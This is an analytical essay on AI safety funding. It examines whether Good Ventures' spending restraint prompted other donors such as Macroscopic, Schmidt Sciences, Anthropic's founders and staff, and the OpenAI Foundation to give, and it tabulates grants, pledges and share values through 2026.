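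Jed McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency. The EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* dates his foundation to November 2023 and cites a job advertisement from that year for someone to distribute $20 million a year for AI safety. That amount would have made the foundation one of the field's larger donors.

Manifund reports that the planned giving apparently never materialized and that the plan has disappeared from the fund's website. The fund's total giving doesn't show how much went to AI safety, because the fund also works on farm animals, criminal justice, climate change and open science. Tax data in Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund* show $35.1 million in grants across all causes in 2024, from assets of $1.3 billion. The AI safety plan would have taken more than half of that year's grant money.

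The record of McCaleb's foundation, The Navigation Fund, is some evidence against the restraint hypothesis. The fund announced its plan before Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, so the withdrawals can't have prompted it. The gaps they left should have suited the fund, which had the money and says in *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* that it supports "opportunities others often overlook." It helped pay for insect welfare and digital minds, both of which Good Ventures had dropped, but the much larger AI safety program apparently did not follow.

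The withdrawals may even have discouraged it, if Habryka was right that the unusual projects Good Ventures dropped had helped attract McCaleb. But nobody has publicly linked the missing $20 million to the withdrawals, and a change of staff or priorities could also explain it. McCaleb may also be supporting some AI safety work through the Astera Institute, which mainly backs a research group called Simplex.

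### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic Ventures began giving large sums to AI safety before ChatGPT was released. Four founders set it up in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and it was later renamed Polaris Ventures. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* records a $15 million commitment in May 2021 to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems can avoid harmful conflict with one another. That September, Macroscopic gave another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon for a laboratory on the same subject. It had about $200 million in assets by July 2022.

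Its public profiles do not give the original source of that money. According to the EA Forum page *Macroscopic Ventures*, it invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since, so those shares are a likely source of Macroscopic's recent growth.

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, according to Manifund's table of AI safety funders, but these figures seem to cover all of its causes. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the organization describes spending up to $100 million a year on grants and investments combined, including work on animal welfare and fanatical ideologies. Its spending on AI safety alone must be lower, perhaps much lower.

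The founders' own concerns explain most of Macroscopic's choices. One founder, David Althaus, co-wrote a 2020 essay on the danger of cruel or power-hungry leaders, and Macroscopic now funds work to stop such people from misusing AI. Its interests in conflict between AI systems and in AI welfare are also distinctive. It sometimes funded work that Good Ventures would not support, including research on digital minds, because of these interests, but it had picked its main themes years before the 2024 withdrawals.

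A newer partnership between Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic fits a known gap more closely. In Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the two offered about $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries such as France, Japan and Canada can help make AI safe. Astralis, which has British and Swedish branches, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It focuses on Europe and Asia, and its grantees include an AI safety center in Singapore.

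Todd's list of gaps included think tanks outside the United States that were wary of American money, and Astralis can fund them without that problem. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, according to a job posting that Manifund cites. But the call for proposals justifies the spending by the speed of AI progress and the influence these countries could have, and doesn't mention Good Ventures. Some of Astralis's donors may have had the gap in mind, but their reasons are private.

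### What happened after ChatGPT

The dates of these and other new funders cluster in 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Macroscopic, under its earlier name, commits $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | German investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa set up the Global Technology Risk Foundation, which starts funding AI safety groups |
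| September 2023 | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund begins |
| October 2023 | Four AI companies and several philanthropists establish the AI Safety Fund |
| November 2023 | McCaleb establishes the Navigation Fund |
| Mid-2024 | Good Ventures announces its withdrawals |
| February 2025 | Schmidt Sciences announces its first 27 projects |

The AI Safety Fund is the most useful case here because its donors were so different. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Tallinn, who had been in the field for over a decade, alongside Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern foundation and Packard, a traditional foundation that funds many causes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also contributed. These donors are unlikely to have all been reacting to one grantmaker's budget policy.

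Public attention explains the cluster of new funders in 2023 better than Good Ventures' restraint does. ChatGPT made advanced AI familiar to people who had never read about AI safety, and the British government held the first international summit on the subject that November. Good Ventures' general budget limit had applied for years, so it can't explain why so many funders appeared in 2023, and the foundation's withdrawals came too late to explain it.

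New wealth helps explain who could give more, and it may account for Macroscopic's growth, but it is a weaker general explanation. Eric Schmidt was a billionaire long before 2023, and the Packard fortune is older still. Attention and visible problems in AI models more plausibly explain their giving.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, which ended a charitable fund that had quickly become a major source of AI safety money. A donor who noticed a shortage in 2023 could therefore have been responding much more to the loss of FTX's money than to Good Ventures' restraint.

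Attention brought in new donors but comparatively little money, at least among foundations with few ties to the field. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants totaling $450,000 for meetings of leading scientists on AI risk. The AI Safety Fund began with a little over $10 million from all its backers combined. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million in 2025 was about 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed that year. Beckers promised much more in September 2026, €50 million over three to seven years, but his foundation had already been supporting the field for three years.

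### Did earlier grants prepare the way?

Public attention could bring a foundation to AI safety, but the foundation still needed researchers to fund. If Karnofsky was right that building up the field would attract other donors, Schmidt Sciences entered the field partly because the dominant funder had given money, and more restraint in earlier years would have left Schmidt Sciences with fewer good proposals.

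There is some evidence for this. Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. One grant FAR AI lists supports a Berkeley researcher studying how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outplay every human at games such as chess. That is close to the third aim of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call. Open Philanthropy also funded AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin, where a researcher later won a Schmidt award.

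The two funders also share ideas and advisers. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out an agenda that draws on work from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving has committed more than $70 million. The program's advisory board includes Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

But many of Schmidt Sciences' best-known grantees had built their careers without needing a new field to employ them. Bengio was famous for other work, and Narayanan's research grew out of computer science and public policy. Funders other than the dominant one were also building the field. Macroscopic helped establish the Cooperative AI Foundation with $15 million, and the foundation became a partner in Schmidt Sciences' call on interacting AI systems.

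Small donors sometimes fund early work that the dominant funder later supports. In 2023, donors on Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants probably crowded in a modest amount of giving. The grants totaled roughly $336 million from 2017 to 2024, while Schmidt Sciences' giving in 2025 and estimated giving in 2026 come to about $30 million. Even if the grants caused all of that giving, they attracted only nine cents for each dollar spent. The true figure for this foundation is almost certainly lower, though the grants may also have drawn in other donors.

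### Restraint was not the main cause

The strong claim is very probably false for all three foundations. Macroscopic was funding AI safety well before the withdrawals. The Navigation Fund also announced its plans before then, but apparently dropped them. Schmidt Sciences started its program after the withdrawals, but it cited a general shortage as its reason and mostly funded the kind of research that Open Philanthropy already supported.

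The weak claim holds in a few areas, mainly digital minds and possibly policy work outside the United States. There, Macroscopic and its partner Astralis funded groups that Good Ventures had left short of money. In most other areas, the dominant funder's restraint doesn't explain why these foundations entered the field or what they chose to fund.

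## Donors with wealth from frontier AI companies

The founders, employees and nonprofit owners of AI companies could give far more than all the donors described so far. Most of their wealth is in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public on November 19, 2026. Many people at Anthropic know staff at the dominant funder and share their ideas about charity, so they are more likely than a foundation such as Schmidt Sciences to know what Good Ventures won't fund. If restraint influences where new donors give, it should influence these donors.

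### How shares become grants

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares that vest (become fully theirs) over time. An employee can irrevocably transfer vested shares to a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic then adds shares of its own. Once the rules allow, the fund sells the shares and makes grants on the employee's advice.

The size of the match depends on when the employee joined. The company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later hires' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. The founders get no match. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of all employees participate.

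Suppose Nora joined Anthropic early, Omar joined later, and each owns 100,000 vested shares. Both give as much as the company will match. The values below use Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Shares donated | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Total for charity | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value at $83 a share | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |

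Nora gives up shares worth $4.15 million, and her fund receives four times that amount. She keeps half her shares and directs twice as many to charity as she ever owned. But the value of her gift depends on the price at which the fund sells. Her 200,000 shares would have been worth $19.4 million at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading and $17.5 million two trading days later.

Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which carry no vote. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Class N shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The lack of a vote should therefore not make the matching shares harder to sell.

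Nora may have to wait before her fund can pay for anything. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most shareholders may not sell during a lock-up of up to 180 days after the listing. The lock-up ends in mid-May 2027 at the latest, but could end sooner after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring. Some staff had an earlier chance to raise cash in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

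Once the lock-up ends, no rule requires a donor-advised fund to pay out a minimum each year. Nora could recommend $500,000 for a research lab in June and leave the other $16 million invested for a decade. Adam Nash runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that Anthropic works with. He told Pollard that young AI workers were already giving. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier generations, though he noted that few technology executives had ever given away most of their fortunes.

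Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because each new share slightly reduces their stake in the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments. TechCrunch, cited by Canelakes, estimates that at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company will add roughly $53 billion. That is $2.30 from Anthropic for each dollar from staff, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-for-one match. The matching shares come to about 3% of the company.

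### What donors have given and what they have promised

Employee giving is only part of the total. The table below values each part at $83 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' shares | $20 billion | Irrevocable once in a donor-advised fund, a pledge until then |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | Promised in the company's written plan, irrevocable once in a donor-advised fund |
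| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Set aside in a company that Anthropic owns, with no dates for paying it out |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
| Later additions to the Public Benefit Fund | Depends on the share price | Hoped for, at the board's discretion |

The first four sources total nearly $250 billion, or about 18% of Anthropic's shares, which is close to the roughly 20% that the company says will go to the public good. The founders' pledge is the largest and least binding of the four. TechCrunch left it out of its total for Anthropic's charitable commitments, which was $156 billion at $95 a share.

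Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, subject to shareholder approval, and has since contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it had chosen a wholly owned limited liability company over a charity so that it could use different forms of giving, which might include large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic therefore still controls the shares, whereas Nora gives up control of hers when she donates them.

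A 50% rise in Anthropic's share price could more than double the fund. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company. If the baseline is $83 a share, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50. The original shares would then be worth $105 billion and the new ones $42 billion.

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days, longer than the employees', though they may be able to sell some shares around day 180.

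The founders could keep the pledge without losing control of the company, which removes one common reason for delay. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that they will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. A founder who retains at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing keeps a say in how to cast those votes, and a founder who gives away 80% still has ten times that minimum.

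### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, may be richer than all of Anthropic's founders combined. AI Coachella Valley (2026) put the foundation's stake at about 26% of OpenAI, or roughly $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. The foundation already owns these shares, so its giving doesn't depend on anyone keeping a personal pledge. But the shares are hard to sell while OpenAI remains private, and as of June 2026 the company had not filed to go public.

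When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health, including cures for diseases, and technical work on "AI resilience." OpenAI compared the resilience work to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect the internet. It did not divide the money between the two causes or set a separate budget for AI safety. Resilience could include safety research, but also defenses against ordinary fraud or hacking.

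The foundation has since hired Michael Belinsky, who knows the field, from Schmidt Sciences. The hire suggests that the foundation takes safety research seriously, but not that it sees its job as filling gaps left by another funder.

### Share prices set the size of these gifts

The founders' pledge has grown enormously without any founder promising a larger share of their wealth.

| Date | Price used | Value of the founders' pledge |
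|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Private valuation of $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| October 2026 | Most recent private share price | $79.4 billion |
| November 2026 | $83 a share | $112 billion |

The pledge nearly tripled in value in about eight months because investors decided that Anthropic was worth more. Coefficient Giving was spending much more on AI safety over the same period, so a shrinking contribution from the dominant funder can't explain the increase.

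Investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in spring 2023, according to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). The founders now own about a tenth of the company. At the 2023 price, 80% of that stake would have been worth about $330 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety from 2017 to 2024. The founders probably owned a larger share then, but their pledge would still have been worth a tiny fraction of what it is worth now.

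The OpenAI Foundation's assets also rise and fall with OpenAI's valuation. A 10% change in that valuation would raise or lower them by about $22 billion, many times the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on course to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Restraint could account for this money only if the replacement rate were extraordinarily high. If the dominant funder had withheld $1 billion from AI safety over the years, and the founders eventually gave the field a twentieth of what they pledged, their giving would total $5.6 billion, or $5.60 for each dollar withheld. The estimated replacement rate for the areas Good Ventures dropped in 2024 was between 10 and 60 cents per dollar.

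### Ties to the dominant funder

Holden Karnofsky connects the two groups more closely than anyone else. Having made the original case for limiting AI safety's share of Open Philanthropy's budget, he now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, one of the seven founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he led the development of the company's safety policy of February 2026. He has also written that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to its nonprofits. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

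Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and few people know Good Ventures' limits better, so Anthropic's donors could easily learn from him about the gaps in its funding. His presence there doesn't show that they chose to give because of those gaps.

Anthropic's staff also have broader ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, his fellow founder Jack Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Ben Mann, another early leader of the company, explained in 2019 why he had come to identify as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

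These ties are easy to exaggerate. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by November, so the 30 at a conference were a very small part of the staff, and three of them were recruiters. Dario and Daniela Amodei have also distanced themselves from the movement. Transformer's guess that dozens or even hundreds of other employees have signed the 10% pledge is plausible but unconfirmed.

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. If that nonprofit funds AI safety work, its grants will look like new money from an AI company's shares. But they will be further giving by the couple behind Good Ventures, the dominant funder, so they should not count as a response to its restraint.

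Tallinn's pledge to give according to the price of ether ended in 2024. If he still holds his Anthropic shares, he has become much richer since then, which could explain why his giving has stayed high even as the dominant funder expanded.

Moskovitz may also have influenced the new donors by example. Technology founders used to put off large-scale giving until long after their companies had gone public, and often until they retired. Facebook co-founders Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg set up their philanthropies with their wives around the time the company went public. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that this had changed expectations about technology wealth. Anthropic's founders made their pledge even earlier, months before their company went public. If Callahan is right, Moskovitz encouraged later donors by giving early and openly, which is a form of crowding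 in.

Existing donors are now adjusting to the new wealth too, whereas the restraint hypothesis concerns new donors adjusting to the old funder. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that if Anthropic's staff were about to give heavily to the charities he cared about, his own dollars would do more good before that money arrived. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to reach this kind of work in future.

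### The reasons these donors give

Dario Amodei has explained the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. In a January 2026 essay about AI's effects on the economy, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that rich people have an obligation to help prevent it. A founder who gives for this reason might well support workers who lose their jobs, and might never fund research on controlling AI systems.

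Amodei's interest in charity also long predates the company. Jared Kaplan, another founder, has recalled a car ride with Amodei when both were doctoral students with little to give away. They were going to an event for holders of an academic fellowship, and spent the ride discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good.

Anthropic's donation match for employees doesn't fit the restraint hypothesis any better. The company was already offering a three-for-one match by early 2023, more than a year before Good Ventures announced its withdrawals, and later made the match less generous for new hires. If the match was meant to offset a shortage of AI safety money, Anthropic had little reason to cut it while the shortage lasted. Employees can also use it for any charity, including those unrelated to AI.

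One donor with AI company shares, the reader of Todd's article who sold an extra $200,000 of OpenAI stock, has named the gaps as a reason for giving. This gift meets the test of motive. However, the donor was already planning to sell shares and reading about where to donate. Knowledge of the gaps made the gift larger or faster, but it didn't turn someone with no interest in AI safety into a donor.

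### Will the money go where Good Ventures won't?

So far, Anthropic's own charitable commitments have mostly gone to causes other than AI safety. The company has set aside $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that sends early-career workers to help nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first Bay Area grants went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar organizations. Anthropic says it does its safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value. Its main example of a problem the Public Benefit Fund might address is unemployment.

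Anthropic's largest contribution to outside work on AI safeguards is the $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. US law bars charitable foundations from backing candidates, so Good Ventures' absence from this work isn't the kind of restraint at issue here. Employees have also given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four such candidates, all Democrats, but this money doesn't support the conservative groups that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund. The Public Benefit Fund can't fund election work because Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving.

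Employees could still make different funding choices from their company. Transformer expected them to favor groups that test AI models, study how to make them follow human intentions, or design practical rules for developers. Good Ventures already supports plenty of this work. Transformer thought that PauseAI and MIRI, which both want a halt to the AI race, were unlikely to get much, since few people want to fund campaigns against their own employer. Good Ventures has also stopped funding MIRI. The new donors may therefore leave the same gap in funding for such groups as Good Ventures, with Tallinn still the main large donor willing to fill it.

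These donors are more likely to fill the gap in research on digital minds. Anthropic has published its thinking on whether its models might have moral status, so its staff have probably thought about the question more than most donors have. But Good Ventures became open to funding this research again in October 2025, more than 18 months before most employees will be able to sell their shares.

Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. GiveDirectly is preparing to expand, and the head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects considerable new support for animal causes. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children.

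Good Ventures' limits could have more influence once these donors start asking for advice. Most of them have demanding jobs and little time to study charities, and both Coefficient Giving and Longview steer new donors toward projects that suit those donors better than they suit Good Ventures. If Nora asked either organization where to send her $500,000, she might well fund a group that Good Ventures had turned down, without learning why it was recommended. Transformer suggested that the Astralis Foundation would benefit in the same way, but Astralis refuses money from employees of the major AI companies.

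The strong claim does not hold for these donors, given the size of the money and almost all the reasons they have given for donating it. The weak claim is true of the OpenAI shareholder's $200,000 if it reached the areas Todd described, and it could become true of much more money. Most of Anthropic's employees will be able to make their first large gifts in spring 2027, but the founders may not be able to make most of theirs until November.

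## The dominant funder's expansion in 2026

Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, is already spending far more on AI safety. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its restraint had been bringing in other donors, an expansion this large should have led some of them to give less.

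### How large the increase is

In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some Coefficient Giving teams would concentrate on starting organizations that could spend much more in 2027 and 2028. That work takes far more staff time per dollar than enlarging an existing grant. On a job page, Coefficient Giving forecast around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity combined in 2026. By September, AI commitments alone were on course to exceed that amount, and biosecurity had received more than $150 million.

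Coefficient Giving's funding for other causes grew too. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Its AI work and its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell would alone use up all of that, so the final total will probably be higher. AI safety's share has therefore probably risen from about a third in 2025 to a little under half. The dominant funder relaxed its limit on AI safety largely by increasing its whole budget, which it still divides among causes.

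Older estimates put the funder's AI safety spending at only about $50 million a year. That figure comes from Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, where Berger used it for technical research projects alone. Those projects made up little more than a quarter of the $168 million the organization committed that year.

Counts based on the public grants database can be lower still. One reader counted $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024. The database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and some grants appear late or not at all. In autumn 2026, according to Manifund, the two main lists of AI and catastrophic risk grants showed about $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August.

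The $1 billion measures commitments rather than payments. A three-year grant counts in full in the year Coefficient Giving approves it, so groups will spend part of the 2026 total in 2027 and later.

### Bigger grants, approved faster

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. Resolution does theoretical research on making AI systems follow human intentions, and plans to automate much of the work. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

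Redwood Research, which develops safety measures meant to work even if an AI model tries to get around them, will receive more than $70 million over two years. It had already received $36 million in November 2025. Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. The three grants total nearly $300 million.

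Staff encouraged some of this growth. They now ask strong groups how they could use more money, including for computing power and salaries competitive with those at AI companies. In September Coefficient Giving also opened Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for new safety organizations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, and up to $200 million or more to expand a project that works.

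Approvals have also become faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and staff have shortened their investigations. When Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, proposed an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after their first conversation.

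These changes relax two kinds of restraint, the budget limit and slow spending. They do less about excluded areas, and they may make caps on a single donor's share harder to meet. Redwood's new grant is about $35 million a year. If Redwood wanted no more than half its income from Good Ventures, it would need to raise another $35 million a year elsewhere. Redwood has not announced such a limit, but Coefficient Giving has said that many of its top grantees want one. For those groups, larger grants from the dominant funder increase the need for other donors.

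### Spending now because others will give later

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for moving faster on AI. One is that it now thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cited rapid progress in AI models, their growing ability to write software on their own, and AI companies' revenue growth. Money saved for the 2030s could be spent too late to help, and this would be true even if there were no other donors.

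The other reason was a possible wave of new donors. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving wants them to start growing before the new money arrives. Under the restraint hypothesis, other donors gave more because the dominant funder held back. In 2026, by contrast, the dominant funder stopped holding back partly because it expected other donors to give more.

Good Ventures could instead have saved its money and let Anthropic's employees pay for AI safety. Bob makes that choice in Karnofsky's example of the giver's dilemma, keeping his money when he learns that Alice plans to give.

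Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why it did the reverse in global health. Its models suggest that a field does the most good when total funding is fairly even from year to year. Suppose Good Ventures has $2 billion to spend over two years, while other donors will give $500 million in the first year and $2.5 billion in the second. If Good Ventures gives $1 billion each year, the field receives $1.5 billion and then $3.5 billion, so good projects go unfunded in the first year while weaker ones get money in the second. If it gives everything in the first year, the field receives $2.5 billion each year.

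Coefficient Giving increased its global health spending mainly because of expected future giving, with faster AI progress a secondary reason. It raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, and halved the amount of good that a dollar must do for a global health grant to qualify. Expectations about future money can evidently lead it to spend more even where the argument about AI timelines is weaker.

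But some of that future money is Good Ventures' own. Coefficient Giving reported in late 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. It might therefore have expanded its giving even without the prospect of new donors. Coefficient Giving also said that Good Ventures had long preferred a faster pace, and that expecting more future funding made staff more willing to agree to one.

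AI safety commitments doubled in 2025, but Coefficient Giving wrote in July 2026 that its expectations of future funding had changed a lot in just a few months. The expected wave of funding therefore can't explain much of the 2025 increase, which followed Berger's admission that technical safety spending had been too slow. It probably explains part of the much larger increase in 2026, along with shorter timelines and Good Ventures' own wealth.

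The expected funding may still fall short. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) forecasts future funding by multiplying three uncertain quantities: the value of very volatile assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that philanthropy that will reach the cause. By its estimate, funding is as likely to be far above the forecast as it is to be low or zero. If little reaches AI safety, groups that have doubled or tripled in size will have to shrink or rely even more on the dominant funder.

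Spending early could also discourage the donors it is meant to prepare for. When a large funder pays for the best projects, the remaining projects do less good per dollar, and a new donor may prefer another cause. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this effect for GiveWell's charities. It called some reaction of this kind "perfectly rational," but thought donors would be wrong to react too strongly, because early gifts would still help charities grow.

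### Kaufman's case for giving early

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman applied similar reasoning to his own donations. He asked readers to imagine that other people would give his favorite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next, and that he had $200,000 to donate, either all at once or half in each year.

| Kaufman's choice | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year |
|---|---|---|
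| Give $200,000 now | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Give $100,000 each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

The choice concerns only the second $100,000, which raises the charity's income by 9% if given now and by 1% if given next year. If each 1% increase in income does the same amount of good, the money does about nine times as much good now.

Kaufman put less weight on diminishing returns than on the difficulty charities have in growing suddenly. He knew from running a biosecurity project that expansion takes time. A charity that receives $1.2 million now can hire people who will help it use $10 million well later. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, since his money would have made more difference then.

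Kaufman allowed that Anthropic might fail, that its shares might stay hard to sell for a long time, or that its staff might favor other causes. Events have mostly removed the first two doubts. When he wrote, people were discussing a valuation of about $300 billion, and a prediction market's median date for the listing was June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at a valuation Pollard put at $1.5 trillion. It is still uncertain whether its staff will support the causes Kaufman cares about.

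One of Kaufman's readers objected that large funders should already have moved money from years when it did less good to years when it did more, so the value of a dollar should not fall sharply from one year to the next. Coefficient Giving's 2026 expansion moves money in this way, which weakens the case for small donors to hurry. If other people gave Kaufman's charity $5 million this year instead of $1 million, his second $100,000 would raise its income by 2% now or 1% next year. The advantage of giving early would shrink from about ninefold to twofold. His argument is now strongest for groups that Coefficient Giving does not fund.

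### Who is paying for the growth

Manifund's bulletin of AI safety funders allows a rough comparison. Its August 2026 edition put the listed funders' giving at about $550 million in 2025 and forecast about $1.8 billion for 2026. The table below shows how the forecasts had changed by November 1. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the 2025 column uses the November figures.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, August forecast | 2026, November forecast |
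|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | Not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Smaller funders | 22 | About 20 | 73 |
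| **Total** | **566** | **About 1,790** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **56%** | **54%** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly half of the expected increase in both forecasts. In the August forecast, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation accounted for most of the rest. Their combined share fell from more than 40% to about 30% in the November forecast because Manifund had cut its Longview estimate and added Astralis.

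The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total is about $29 million higher in 2026 than in 2025, and Moskovitz contributed about $29 million. Tallinn's 2026 contribution was about the same as the fund's entire 2025 total, so he added almost nothing to the increase. Schmidt Sciences accounts for less than 1% of it.

Many of the numbers are guesses:

- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list. The $250 million assumes more to come, and resilience includes biological defenses and AI's effects on young people.
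- The August figure for Longview doubled half a year's growth in its running total. The November figure comes from a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.
- Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes.
- Astralis had raised a little over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year. It was already making grants before 2026, so the table overstates its growth.

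Under more cautious assumptions, Coefficient Giving's share would fall by 10 percentage points instead of 18, to 62%. These assumptions are that the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million, Macroscopic repeats its $30 million from 2025 and Astralis stops at $60 million. Total funding for 2026 would then be about $1.6 billion.

The table also counts some dollars twice. Lightcone Commons passes on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the former Long-Term Future Fund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Even removing all the money from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund would lower the 2026 forecast by less than 4%.

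It is harder to tell who controls the money. The table lists Moskovitz's $29 million under the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although it comes from the couple behind Good Ventures. Counting it with Coefficient Giving's grants would raise the dominant funder's share to about 56%. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an article by Coefficient Giving staff, forecasts about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures in 2026 "plus more" from dozens of other funders. Some of those funders may also appear in the table as clients of Longview or contributors to Astralis.

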